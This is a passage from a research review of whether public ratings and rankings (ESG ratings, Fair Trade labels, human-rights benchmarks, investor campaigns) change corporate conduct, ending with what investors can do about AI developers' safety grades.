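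Funds with two, three or four globes had similar flows. Morningstar also published each fund's exact percentile and raw score in smaller type, but investors largely ignored both. As a result, they withdrew money from funds just inside the bottom 10% but not from nearly identical funds just outside it. If readers treat the grades in the *AI Safety Index* the same way, they will notice which company came first and which ones failed, and overlook most of the differences among the rest.

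Hartzmark and Sussman tested why investors behaved this way by asking business students and online participants about funds with different numbers of globes. Participants expected five-globe funds to earn more and be less risky. The actual five-globe funds did not earn higher returns in the 11 months after the launch, but that period is too short to settle whether they do. Participants who considered environmental or social factors also put more money into five-globe funds than their expectations about returns and risk could explain.

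Investors may also have misread what the rating measured. When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people what sustainability means for a company, 79% mentioned the environment and no other topic reached 50%. Morningstar's scores also covered social issues and how companies are run. Morningstar compared funds within categories, so a fund that invests only in energy companies could earn five globes by holding the better-scored ones.

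These flows show that a simple public rating can quickly move billions of dollars, but the money moved between funds, not companies. The manager of a one-globe fund earns lower fees and has a reason to hold better-rated companies. The companies in the fund are affected only to the extent that its sales of their shares change the share price.

### Share prices after a change of rating

In *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) studied how environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings affect the companies rated. They compared five major ratings and found that only those of MSCI, a large provider of stock indices and ratings, could explain which shares were held by American ESG funds, which promise to take these matters into account. An agency can publish ratings for years without any large group of investors using them.

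ESG funds reduced their holdings in companies that MSCI downgraded and bought more of those it upgraded. Two years later, their ownership was on average 13.1% lower after a downgrade and 17.1% higher after an upgrade, according to figures from an earlier draft of the study quoted by FaithInvest, a network for religious investors. That draft covered 3,665 companies, with 2,545 upgrades and 2,133 downgrades between 2013 and 2020, according to the investment research site CXO Advisory.

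Because the funds took up to two years to adjust, Berg and colleagues infer that fund managers mainly use the ratings to comply with their funds' rules. A manager who had learned something important about a company's prospects would sell at once, while one who only needed to keep the portfolio's average rating above a limit could wait.

Share prices also moved slowly. In the year after a downgrade, a company's shares returned 2.37% less than otherwise comparable shares, and upgrades had a weaker positive effect. If investors had required a return of 8% a year and the company's expected profits stayed the same, a price 2.37% lower would raise its cost of capital by about 19 basis points, to 8.19%. Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate is less than half a basis point.

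The comparison overstates the effect of selling if something else caused part of the price fall. MSCI does not downgrade companies at random. It may downgrade a company after an accident or a lawsuit that also reduces expected profits, and investors may take a long time to work out the cost.

Companies changed little even when their share price fell. Berg and colleagues found that upgrades and downgrades had no significant effect on companies' later spending on buildings and equipment. Companies adjusted their ESG practices only in governance, which includes the make-up of the board. A company can usually appoint another independent director sooner than it can rebuild a refinery, and a rater can easily see the appointment.

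Raters can also reward companies for promising to improve. Bams and Kroft (2023) found that socially responsible investors tilt their portfolios towards companies with high ratings but poor actual performance, because the promised improvements that earn the ratings may not have happened even 15 years later. The cheaper capital that comes with a high rating gives companies a reason to inflate their ratings, so investors who follow ratings closely may make the problem worse.

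### Costlier capital and pollution

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that the most polluting companies polluted considerably more when their financing became more expensive. This is the opposite of what campaigners expect when they urge investors to sell polluters' shares to raise those companies' cost of capital. Cheaper financing hardly changed the environmental impact of the least polluting companies.

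A likely reason is that cleaner production often requires investment. A power company with cheap finance can replace an old coal plant, while one short of money may run the plant for another ten years. Green companies have little pollution left to remove, so their financing costs have little effect on how much they pollute.

Hartzmark and Shue also criticise investors for judging companies by percentage cuts in emissions. Suppose a power company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and an insurer emits 20,000. A 1% cut by the power company would save 100,000 tonnes, five times as much as the insurer would save by eliminating its emissions. Yet many sustainable funds would exclude the power company and praise the insurer. A ranking that scores companies on percentage cuts encourages the same mistake.

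The finding is about changes in financing costs in general, not changes caused by a rating. If selling shares barely affects the cost of capital, as Berk and van Binsbergen argue, then selling them cannot do much harm through financing costs either.

Chatterji and Toffel found that pressure makes polluters cleaner and Hartzmark and Shue found that it makes them dirtier, but they studied different kinds of pressure. A poor KLD rating, which Chatterji and Toffel studied, embarrassed a company without necessarily costing it money, and the company could respond by fixing leaks. More expensive capital, which Hartzmark and Shue studied, makes large improvements harder to afford. If both results are right, something other than more expensive capital probably led the companies in the KLD study to clean up.

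### Supply contracts and press releases

Corporate customers can also react to ratings. Darendeli, Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *The Role of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Information in Supply-Chain Contracting*, studied suppliers that a rating agency had begun to cover. Suppliers with low ratings lost corporate customers relative to those with high ratings. However, a supplier that loses a contract may look for a less demanding customer instead of improving.

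Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied the effects of publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces fined above a cutoff of roughly $40,000. A factory fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first appears in a press release. Johnson compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff.

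After a press release, inspectors found about 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. Injuries also fell, so the employers had changed more than their records. His evidence suggests that they wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who might have read the news and asked about conditions at their own plant.

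The cutoff makes this design stronger than a comparison of good and bad companies, because the same agency had inspected and fined the workplaces on both sides of it. But there are two important differences between these press releases and a safety ranking. The agency named an employer that had broken a specific law, and it could inspect neighbouring workplaces next. A ranking's private publisher usually judges legal conduct and has no inspectors.

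### Money, conduct and the missing link

Each design covers only part of the chain from publication to changed conduct:

| Study | Event | What changed | Part of the chain covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Toffel | KLD rates more companies | Poorly rated companies pollute less | Publication to conduct, with the audience's actions unobserved |
| Sharkey and Bromley | KLD rates more competitors | Rated companies, and some unrated ones, pollute less | Publication to conduct, including at competitors |
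| Lewis and Carlos | KLD rates companies as generous | Those companies give less | Publication to conduct, in the wrong direction |
| Hartzmark and Sussman | Morningstar introduces globes | Money moves between funds | The audience sees, believes and acts |
| Berg and colleagues | MSCI changes a rating | Ownership and share prices move; only governance practices follow | The audience's action, its cost and the company's response |
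| Hartzmark and Shue | Financing costs change | Brown companies pollute more when capital costs more | Cost to conduct, without a rating |
| Darendeli and colleagues | An agency rates more suppliers | Low-rated suppliers lose customers | The audience's action and its cost |
| Johnson | A regulator publicises large fines | Nearby workplaces become safer | Publicity to conduct, with indirect evidence about workers |

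Most of these studies find a change in either money or conduct, but few can show that one caused the other. Berg and colleagues come closest for investors because they observed ownership, prices and conduct after the same rating changes. Ownership and prices changed much more than conduct. Johnson comes closest to linking publicity with safer conduct, but he inferred the workers' role rather than observing them threatening to leave. A direct test would compare companies with the same bad rating to see whether those that lost the most investors, customers or employees then improved the most.

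## Field experiments with shoppers and job applicants

Researchers can rarely change a company's rating, but they can change what shoppers or job applicants read about the company. In a field experiment, they randomly vary this information in a real shop or on a real job site, then compare what people buy or how much pay they ask for. Because the assignment is random, the message almost certainly caused any large and consistent difference between the groups. Field experiments can therefore show how people act once they have the information, which several of the natural experiments could not observe.

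Surveys cost less than field experiments, but they may overstate how much a responsibility ranking would sway shoppers. In a 1999 American survey, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if they knew it did not come from a sweatshop. In 2006, more than three quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, whose certifiers guarantee farmers a minimum price and forbid child labour. But Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) report in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* that Americans spent less than $5 each on Fair Trade goods in 2011. They suspect that some survey respondents gave the answer that made them look good.

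Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, describe the same contrast for clothing. Shoppers say they care deeply about factory conditions, but the market for clothes sold as made under good conditions is small. Many shoppers may never have come across such clothes, so low sales don't prove that people exaggerate their concern. A fairer test gives shoppers the information while they are shopping.

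### Fair Trade labels on coffee

Earlier researchers had put a "good working conditions" label on some of a department store's athletic socks. But any label can attract a shopper's attention, whatever is written on it. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira therefore compared the Fair Trade label with a placebo, a label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand name.

The trial ran in 26 New England supermarkets in 2008 and 2009, using the two best-selling coffees that the chain sold loose from bins. Both were already Fair Trade certified, but few shoppers would have noticed. Half the stores displayed the Fair Trade label for four weeks while the other half displayed the placebo, and then they swapped.

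Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label, or 8% in a simpler analysis. A typical store sold about $300 worth of them a week, so the label added roughly $30 a week. Sales of the most similar unlabelled coffee fell by 9%, and total sales of loose coffee barely changed. Some of the gain therefore probably came from customers switching from that coffee, but Hainmueller and colleagues could not tell how much without records of individual customers.

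In a second experiment, they raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound in some stores and put up a label that linked the higher price to Fair Trade. Customers reacted in two very different ways:

- **The dearer coffee**, which normally cost $11.99, sold about as well as before. Judging by past price promotions, an 8% increase would normally have cut its sales by about a third.
- **The cheaper coffee**, which normally cost $10.99, lost about 30% of its sales. Sales of the only other coffee at the old price rose by about 16%.

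The result for the dearer coffee is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a 13% fall in sales to an 18% rise.

These results only partly support the surveys. More than half of the coffee buyers in the 2006 survey had said they would pay at least a dollar more, and buyers of the more expensive coffee apparently did. Buyers of the cheaper coffee responded to the extra dollar much as they would to any other price rise, despite the label. The stores were also in areas where more than half of adults had a degree, so shoppers elsewhere may care less about the label.

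The label had a large advantage over a ranking because it was on the coffee bin. A shopper who reads a ranking in a magazine has to remember it when she reaches the shelf. If one shopper in ten had seen such a ranking and reacted as strongly as these shoppers did to the label, sales would have changed by about 1%.

### Asking for less pay

People also say in surveys that they would accept lower pay from a responsible employer. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested this in two trials with people who believed they were applying for ordinary work.

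In the first experiment, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Some of the 434 American workers in her sample read only that the company was checking whether they were eligible, while others also read about its donations to charity. Each worker then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for one minute of interpreting an image. She drew the actual payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had said they would accept that amount. Workers had a reason to be honest because overstating their minimum could not raise the payment and might lose them the task.

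Workers who read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents. The difference is 11%, but in this sample it could plausibly be due to chance. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect ratings from previous employers. Without the donation message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. However, this comparison is based on few people, since by a rough calculation only about 23 workers with perfect ratings did not receive the message.

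For the second trial, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring on Elance, a website for freelancers. Of the 79 freelancers who bid for its data-entry jobs, some had read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131.

Part of this gap came from a few very high bids in the group that did not read the message. Leaving out extreme bids and adjusting for differences between the bidders reduces it to about $30. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, so Burbano could not be sure that social responsibility alone caused the gap. Although she assigned the message at random, 46% of those who did not read it lived in the United States, compared with 26% of those who did. Adjusting for location and other characteristics still leaves a gap of about $49.

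Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they had interpreted the donations. Those who saw the donations as a sign that the company treated its employees well had asked for less money. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that applicants may care about a company's responsibility partly for selfish reasons. If so, a ranking of how companies treat their employees would influence applicants more than a ranking of how they treat everyone else.

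### More applicants and better work

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They emailed details to the 1,103 people who replied, randomly offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the emails also contained four sentences explaining that some clients were charities, which the company charged only its costs.

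| Share of people who applied | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the four sentences | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| With the four sentences | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four sentences increased applications by about 24%, and the extra $4 an hour increased them by about 32%. If applications rise in proportion to pay, the sentences attracted as many extra applicants as about an extra $3 an hour would have.

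Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 randomly chosen applicants for up to ten days. The hires worked from home, recording details such as litter and potholes in street photographs. Those who had read the four sentences before applying took about 15% less time per photograph and were about 4% more accurate, though they worked fewer hours a day. The speed and accuracy estimates are less direct than the application rates because they come from a statistical model meant to separate lasting differences between workers from daily variation and learning.

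A poor reputation can lower the quality of a company's workers when the company never runs short of applicants. Even without the four sentences, at least 30% of people applied, so the company would have had no trouble filling its posts, but the workers it hired would have been slower and less accurate. The simple economic argument doesn't account for this, because it assumes an employer can replace a reluctant applicant with an equally good one who doesn't mind its conduct.

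Conduct also affected how hard people worked once hired. On alternate days, the company reminded workers that they were working for a charitable client. On those days they spent about 24% less time on each photograph and 42% less time idle between photographs, with hardly any loss of accuracy. If bad news has the opposite effect, employees who lose faith in their employer could cost it money without resigning. However, Hedblom and colleagues mention an experiment by List and Momeni in which responsibility programmes led some employees to misbehave at work.

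### Which applicants respond

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) studied a wider range of jobs in Brazil. The team worked with Catho, a large job-matching website, where 1,206 users each rated 20 invented job advertisements on a seven-point scale. The researchers added a positive signal about the employer's ESG practices, such as recycling or rules against bribery, to some of the advertisements at random. Participants knew the jobs were not real, but they had a reason to answer carefully because Catho would use their ratings to recommend real ones.

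On average, an ESG signal raised a job's appeal as much as a 10% increase in the average wage, and about 60% as much as the option to work from home. In the researchers' model of the labour market, skilled workers valued ESG practices at roughly 15% of their wage, while unskilled workers valued them at about 1%.

Preferences also differed by race and politics, with white and liberal applicants caring most about an employer's responsibility. In *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2025) found that no other benefit tested divided applicants as much. Rauter (2025), one of the researchers, writes in a summary, *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, that most of the 17 other benefits, such as private pensions and medical cover, appealed about equally to every group. An employer that advertises its responsibility may therefore gain a great deal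 with some applicants and almost nothing with others.

The strongest signals were environmental practices and certificates from outside organisations, especially B Corp, which certifies companies that meet social and environmental standards. Statements about social practices or governance had no clear effect on average. The certificate result is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a ranking, because an outsider had judged the company. But companies choose whether to display a certificate, and those that fail to earn one would not advertise it.

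The 10% figure may be too high. Before participants rated the jobs, the researchers explained ESG practices and said that advertisements might mention them, which probably made participants pay more attention to those practices. Rating a job highly is also easier than taking a pay cut. The method is more reliable than an ordinary survey, but it does not show how people would choose between two real offers.

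### Lower wages at greener companies

Wage records show what people actually earn, often in full-time jobs that last for years. According to Colonnelli and colleagues, Krueger, Metzger and Wu found that workers in Sweden earn substantially less at more environmentally sustainable companies. Economists would expect this if people accept lower pay to work for a greener company, the compensating difference described earlier.

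Researchers cannot tell from wage records whether this is the reason. Greener companies may be in lower-paying industries or offer shorter hours. Less productive workers may also be more likely to choose responsible employers, as Burbano points out, which would lower average pay even if nobody had given up any wages. Researchers can compare people with similar jobs and education, but employers know things about their staff that payroll records don't contain.

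The experiment found that Brazilians would accept lower pay to work for a responsible company. Rauter reports that larger and higher-paying companies in Brazil are more likely to invest in ESG practices, so a comparison of wages alone could wrongly suggest that workers demand extra pay to join them.

A wage gap between two groups of companies is also weak evidence of what a new ranking would do, because the gap may have built up over decades as people sorted themselves into jobs they liked. If a company drops from a B to a D this year, the average wage at companies with a D does not show how many of its current staff will ask for more money or leave.

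### From data entry to AI research

Suppose an AI researcher earns $500,000 a year. If she valued a responsible employer at 10% of her pay, as the average Brazilian applicant did, she would give up $50,000 a year to work for one. At the 15% estimated for skilled workers, she would give up $75,000. A badly ranked developer that had to pay 200 such researchers an extra $50,000 each would spend $10 million more a year.

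This extrapolation has little support. It assumes that the amount of pay people will give up rises in proportion to their income, which the experiment doesn't show, and half of the Brazilian participants earned no more than 2,750 reais a month. A researcher who already has more money than she needs might give up far more than 10%, while one who expects to become rich from her employer's shares might give up nothing.

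None of these experiments studied AI researchers, and most of the jobs were short and simple. A researcher who joins the wrong laboratory may lose several years, compared with the minute lost by a Mechanical Turk worker who chose the wrong employer. She therefore has more reason to care about the laboratory's conduct, but also about its computing power, her colleagues and what she will be able to publish.

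The applicants in the American trials also knew almost nothing about the employer, so a few sentences could change their whole impression of it. AI researchers often know people at the companies they might join and have followed the arguments about safety for years. A grade that confirms what they already believe will not change how much pay they ask for. Researchers may also disagree about what responsible conduct is, and one who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated might prefer the company with the lower grade.

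All of these experiments compared good news about a company with no news. Except for the certificates, employers supplied the good news about themselves, so applicants had reason to doubt it. An independent ranking may be more believable, and it can also include bad news, which might provoke a stronger reaction than praise. But in the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, the three highest-graded developers all fell in the C range, so a researcher choosing among them would find that the reviewers considered them similarly mediocre.

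## Records of shareholder engagement and of investor campaigns built on rankings

Investors who keep their shares in a badly ranked company can ask it to change a practice in private talks, known as engagement. They can also file a shareholder proposal, a request that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Proposals are public, but outsiders usually learn about engagement only from investors' own records.

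### One large investor's record

*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises a study of shareholder engagement records by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li. A large, unnamed asset manager gave them its files on 2,152 requests to 613 American listed companies between 1999 and 2009. Each request could involve several letters, calls or meetings. The asset manager recorded a success when the company made the requested change.

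The shareholder engagement succeeded 18% of the time, on average almost a year and a half after first contact. Requests about corporate governance, such as executive pay, succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 13% for environmental and social requests, which also took more contacts.

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, gives success rates for narrower topics. About 18% of requests on environmental management succeeded, compared with 17% on labour standards and below 10% on human rights, public health and sustainability reporting. These figures slightly understate the investor's success, because some requests were still open when the data ended in 2009.

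The asset manager owned on average only 0.1% of each company, and it was no more successful where it owned more. Companies agreed more often if they had a reputation to protect and could afford the change, such as those that advertised heavily or held a lot of cash. Working with other investors or campaigners also helped, especially on environmental and social requests.

The requests do not seem to have hurt shareholders. Over the year after first contact, shares in the companies approached returned 2.3% more than shares in companies of similar size. The difference was 7.1% where the request succeeded and undetectable where it failed. Companies that agreed to environmental or social requests also went on to earn more on their assets than companies that refused. Karakaş thinks the changes may have made customers and employees more loyal.

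### Companies that would have changed anyway

These results do not show how much the investor influenced the companies. Suppose an investor asks 100 companies to publish a recycling plan and 18 do so. If 15 of them were already drafting one, the investor influenced at most three. The returns have a similar problem, since a company with spare cash and good managers may be more likely to agree to a request and also more likely to do well on the stock market.

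One of the successes the asset manager recorded in the draft shows how hard it is to assign credit. The asset manager contacted a well-known technology company three times about the environment, and the company then announced a plan to take back and recycle its products. But Greenpeace had already publicly demanded that the company become greener, and may have influenced the plan more than the asset manager did.

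Researchers call this a selection problem, because investors choose which companies to approach and may choose those most likely to give in. Selection can also make investors look less effective than they are. This asset manager favoured large, poorly performing companies, some of which may have been unusually hard to persuade.

Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, partly avoided the problem. They studied 265 large American companies from 2010 to 2016. Every year the nonprofit CDP asks companies to describe their exposure to three kinds of climate risk: new regulation, physical damage such as flooding, and other risks such as harm to their reputation. Flammer and colleagues counted how many of the three each company disclosed and found an average of 2.2.

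After an environmental shareholder proposal, the number of kinds of risk a company disclosed rose by about 0.1, or 4.6%. At that rate, it took roughly ten proposals to get one company to disclose one more kind of risk.

Flammer and colleagues checked whether shareholders had picked easy targets by looking at "waves", in which one shareholder files the same proposal at five or more companies in a season. A shareholder who files so widely is less likely to have chosen each company for its willingness to disclose. The effect was larger when estimated from the waves alone, at 0.35, so easy targets probably do not explain the result. The choice of companies is still not random, because a campaigner may pick an industry in which regulators or customers are already demanding more disclosure.

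Most of these proposals lost the vote, so a proposal can influence managers without winning. A nonbinding win can also matter. In 2017, ExxonMobil fought a proposal that asked it to disclose how climate change could hurt its business. After 63% of its shareholders voted for the proposal, the company agreed to disclose this.

Flammer and colleagues measured companies' disclosure but not their pollution, and a power company can describe its flood risk in detail while burning as much coal as before. In an article for the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, Flammer suggests that long-term investors should also lobby governments to make disclosure mandatory, which she thinks would probably work better.

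### A letter to every company that scored zero

Neither study began with a ranking, but investors have used one, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, to choose which companies to approach. The benchmark, published by the nonprofit World Benchmarking Alliance, scores large companies in high-risk industries. Part of the score covers human rights due diligence, the work a company does to find and prevent harm to people in its operations and supply chain. A clothing company, for example, might check whether its suppliers use forced labour.

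In the 2019 edition, 95 of 200 companies, including Starbucks, Costco and Canon, scored zero on all five due diligence indicators. In March 2020, 176 investors who together managed over $4.5 trillion wrote to all 95, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investors with over US$4.5 trillion in assets call out leading companies* (2020). The investors wanted the companies to act before the next assessment began in June.

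In the 2020 edition, 79 of the 95 companies still scored zero, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investors with over US$5.8 trillion in assets criticise weak human rights performance*. The other 16 had improved.

The letter may not have caused even those 16 improvements. A company with a score of zero cannot do worse, so any change in its score is an improvement. The investors also wrote to every company with a zero, which left no similar companies without a letter for comparison. On the other hand, three months was very little time to set up a due diligence process, particularly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the low number of improvements is weak evidence that such letters fail.

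The share of companies scoring zero hardly changed, from 47.5% in 2019 to 46% in 2020, when the benchmark covered 230 companies. In May 2021, a larger group of 208 investors with $5.8 trillion in assets wrote to the 106 companies that had scored zero, according to ICCR's *Investors with US$5.8 Trillion Exhort Companies Scoring 0 on CHRB* (2021).

A score of zero can mean that a company does nothing about human rights or that it publishes nothing about what it does. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement Calling on Companies to Improve Performance* (2020), the text of the first letter, complained of "a lack of public communication". A company could answer that complaint by publicly describing work it was already doing.

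### Kraft Heinz and Tyson Foods

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *How do investors use the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* describes what happened at individual companies. The alliance has an interest in showing that its benchmark works, and so do some of the investors it cites. Aviva Investors, for example, which voted against management at nearly 100 poorly performing companies in 2020, helped found the benchmark.

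The food company Kraft Heinz is the most favourable case. It scored below 10% in 2017 and 2018, and religious investors filed a proposal asking it to report on its human rights risks. The company then published a human rights policy, started a due diligence process and linked executives' pay to carrying out the policy. In 2019 its score rose to between 10% and 20%.

In 2020, however, Kraft Heinz earned only one of the 12 points available for embedding respect for human rights and carrying out due diligence. Investors filed another proposal, and the company promised to assess how its business affects human rights. Linking pay to the policy gives executives a reason to carry it out, but the alliance offers no evidence that conditions improved for the people who grow or pack the company's food.

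Tyson Foods, a meat company, scored zero on due diligence in four editions of the benchmark. Shareholders repeatedly asked it to report on its due diligence, and by 2021 they cited the benchmark in their proposal. Among investors other than the Tyson Limited Partnership, support rose from 23% in 2019 to 79% in 2021. Overall support in 2021 was only 18%, because the partnership controlled most of the votes and, by a rough calculation, cast about three quarters of them. Tyson had not published the report when the alliance wrote its account. The benchmark may have helped to persuade other investors, but the partnership could outvote them, as the founders can at SpaceX and Anthropic.

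### The coalition on ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance also scores 200 large technology companies in its Digital Inclusion Benchmark. In September 2022 it launched a coalition to press some of them on AI. The Alliance reports that the coalition started with 29 financial institutions managing $6.3 trillion (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2022) and had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion by November 2025 (*Plugging the AI transparency gap*, 2025).

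These totals exaggerate the coalition's power over any one company, because they include everything its members manage, from government bonds to property. The members include large European asset managers such as Amundi, but not BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street, which are among the largest shareholders in most big American companies.

The coalition first asked companies to publish AI principles, a statement of the rules they follow when they develop or use AI. A typical principle is that a person should be able to overrule an automated decision. The number of companies with published principles rose quickly:

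| Date | Companies assessed | Companies with AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 14 |
| 2021 | 150 | 20 or 33 (the alliance gives both) |
| Early 2023 | 200 | 44 |
| September 2023 | 200 | 52 |
| September 2024 | 200 | 71 |

Part of this increase comes from assessing more companies, but adoption also accelerated among the original 100, where the number with principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 15 in 2021 and 30 by early 2023.

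It is less clear how much of this the investors caused. The alliance's 2025 report credits the first phase of the campaign with 19 successes among 44 target companies. But the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) reports that the 44 targets came from the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark, and that five of the 19 companies that published principles, including Panasonic, joined the benchmark only in 2023. On those figures, at most 14 of the 44 targets published principles, or 32% instead of 43%.

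The alliance says that companies chosen for talks were more likely to publish principles for the first time. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the investors focused on companies without principles, and only those companies could publish a first set. The 2025 report does not compare the targets with similar companies that also lacked principles but that the investors did not approach, which would be a fairer test.

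Companies also had other reasons to publish principles. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, and customers, journalists and regulators soon began asking many technology companies about AI. The European Union was then preparing its AI law. An electronics company that published principles in 2023 might have been responding to any of these pressures.

The best evidence that the coalition had an effect is that some companies privately told it that investors had prompted or sped up their decision. The alliance does not name or count these companies, and companies may credit their shareholders to flatter them. Still, a campaign that asked for so little could plausibly have sped up a decision.

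Companies that responded to the investors did not always have published AI principles, and some that had a policy did not respond. TSMC, Broadcom and SK Hynix, all chip companies, responded but had not published AI principles when the 2025 report came out. Nvidia has a detailed AI policy, but the alliance lists it as not having responded.

### Principles and practice

A company can publish AI principles without changing any product. Of the 52 companies that had principles in September 2023, only eight clearly showed how they applied them. Six showed that they considered AI when assessing their effects on human rights, and three met all the alliance's expectations.

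The number of companies with a formal body for overseeing AI, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 to 41 in the year to 2024. A committee can change conduct if it has the power to stop a product, but its existence does not show that it has ever done so. Over the same period, among companies with principles, the share whose principles mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, though their number rose from 31 to about 38 because more companies had principles.

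The coalition now asks companies to show who oversees AI, how they apply their principles and how they assess the effects on human rights. After some Microsoft shareholders objected that government agencies had used the company's products to violate human rights, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate and published their findings. Investors can learn much more from such findings than from a set of principles, but publishing them is still only disclosure.

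The alliance's account of the software company SAP comes closer to showing how a company behaves. It reports that SAP has reviewed the ethics of about 1,500 AI projects in recent years and declines those that do not meet its standards. If SAP also published how many projects it had rejected and why, investors could judge whether the review makes a difference. The alliance does not claim that investors caused SAP to introduce the review.

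Progress on impact assessments remains slow. The trade publication Sustainable Investor reported that the alliance again found little information about these assessments in a later study of the same number of technology companies. That study was part of a wider review of 2,000 companies.

### Ranking Digital Rights

Investors have also used scores from Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses how technology companies treat their users' privacy and freedom of expression. Members of the AI coalition drew on its index to compare companies with their rivals. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights runs a campaign for investors based on the index, and the campaign group Access Now runs another for civil society.

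The World Benchmarking Alliance recommends this arrangement as a model. Campaigners often know more about the people technology harms, while investors have more financial influence. The alliance also warns that close coordination between the two can backfire where regulators are hostile to collective pressure, which is a reason to keep their campaigns separate.

According to the alliance, the latest edition of the index, from 2025, showed that the largest technology companies had stopped making progress on long-standing problems and that some had become markedly worse. Investor pressure may have prevented a steeper decline, but it did not produce steady improvement.

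### Who answers the investors

By the end of November 2025, the AI coalition had tried to reach 76 companies. The alliance counts 52 of them (68%) as having responded, including any that only acknowledged a message. Only 31 (41%) agreed to a meeting.

The largest companies were the hardest to reach. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively, giving investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Alphabet and Amazon only briefly acknowledged the coalition's messages.

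Some large companies were more willing to deal with the alliance's researchers than with the investors. Companies that responded only to the researchers had, on average, twice the revenue of those that responded only to the investors, though a few very large companies account for most of the difference. Large companies may have preferred the researchers because they could comment on a draft assessment and point to evidence that might raise their score. Very large companies with plenty of capital may also have little to lose by ignoring a shareholder's letter.

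Of the nine developers that the *AI Safety Index* grades, the campaign targeted only Meta and the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba responded, Alphabet sent little more than an acknowledgement, and Meta did not respond. None of the other six (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai) was yet a listed company or part of one when the alliance published its report in December 2025, so the coalition's members could not have bought their shares on a stock exchange.

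The coalition has also expanded more slowly than planned. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2024) reported that its members planned to extend their work to all 200 companies in the benchmark, but they had approached fewer than half by late 2025. The alliance now recommends stronger measures against companies that do not respond, including talks with their boards, shareholder proposals and publishing their names. Its 2025 report already names them, in a list of how each company responded.

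## Company filings and ballots: what investors can do at AI developers

Z.ai, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are now listed, so investors can read their accounts and sell their shares whenever they like. But at SpaceX and Anthropic, investors cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek remain private.

### What private investors can demand

Shareholders in a listed American company have legal rights, such as access to audited accounts and the chance to put proposals to a vote. Investors in a private company rely mainly on what they negotiated before they paid. They might ask for a seat on the board, regular financial reports or a veto over a sale of the company. An investor worried about a low safety grade could also insist that outsiders test every new model. Once the developer has the money, the investor has much less leverage until the next funding round.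 These contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders rarely learn whether anyone asked for a safety commitment.

DeepSeek is the hardest of the three to influence in this way, because it belongs to its founder and his hedge fund. Mistral has large outside shareholders, and one of them, ASML, could complain about a bad grade as both an owner and a customer.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but a nonprofit foundation, not its investors, controls the operating company. That company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI reached an agreement with state attorneys general about its structure in October 2025. If that structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement. Investors who care only about returns could therefore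 weaken a company's safeguards by offering less for its shares.

People who cannot buy shares in OpenAI can buy shares in Microsoft, one of its largest investors, and ask Microsoft how it uses its influence. But Microsoft does not control OpenAI, and it earns more from its stake if OpenAI grows quickly.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares but did not go ahead. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said 2026 was an "ill-advised moment" to list because OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments and the rest of the industry, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*.

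OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. On 8 June it said a listing might take a while because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. SpaceX's shares had just fallen sharply after a rapid rise (Business Today, *2026 public debut*), which made it risky to sell shares in another expensive technology company.

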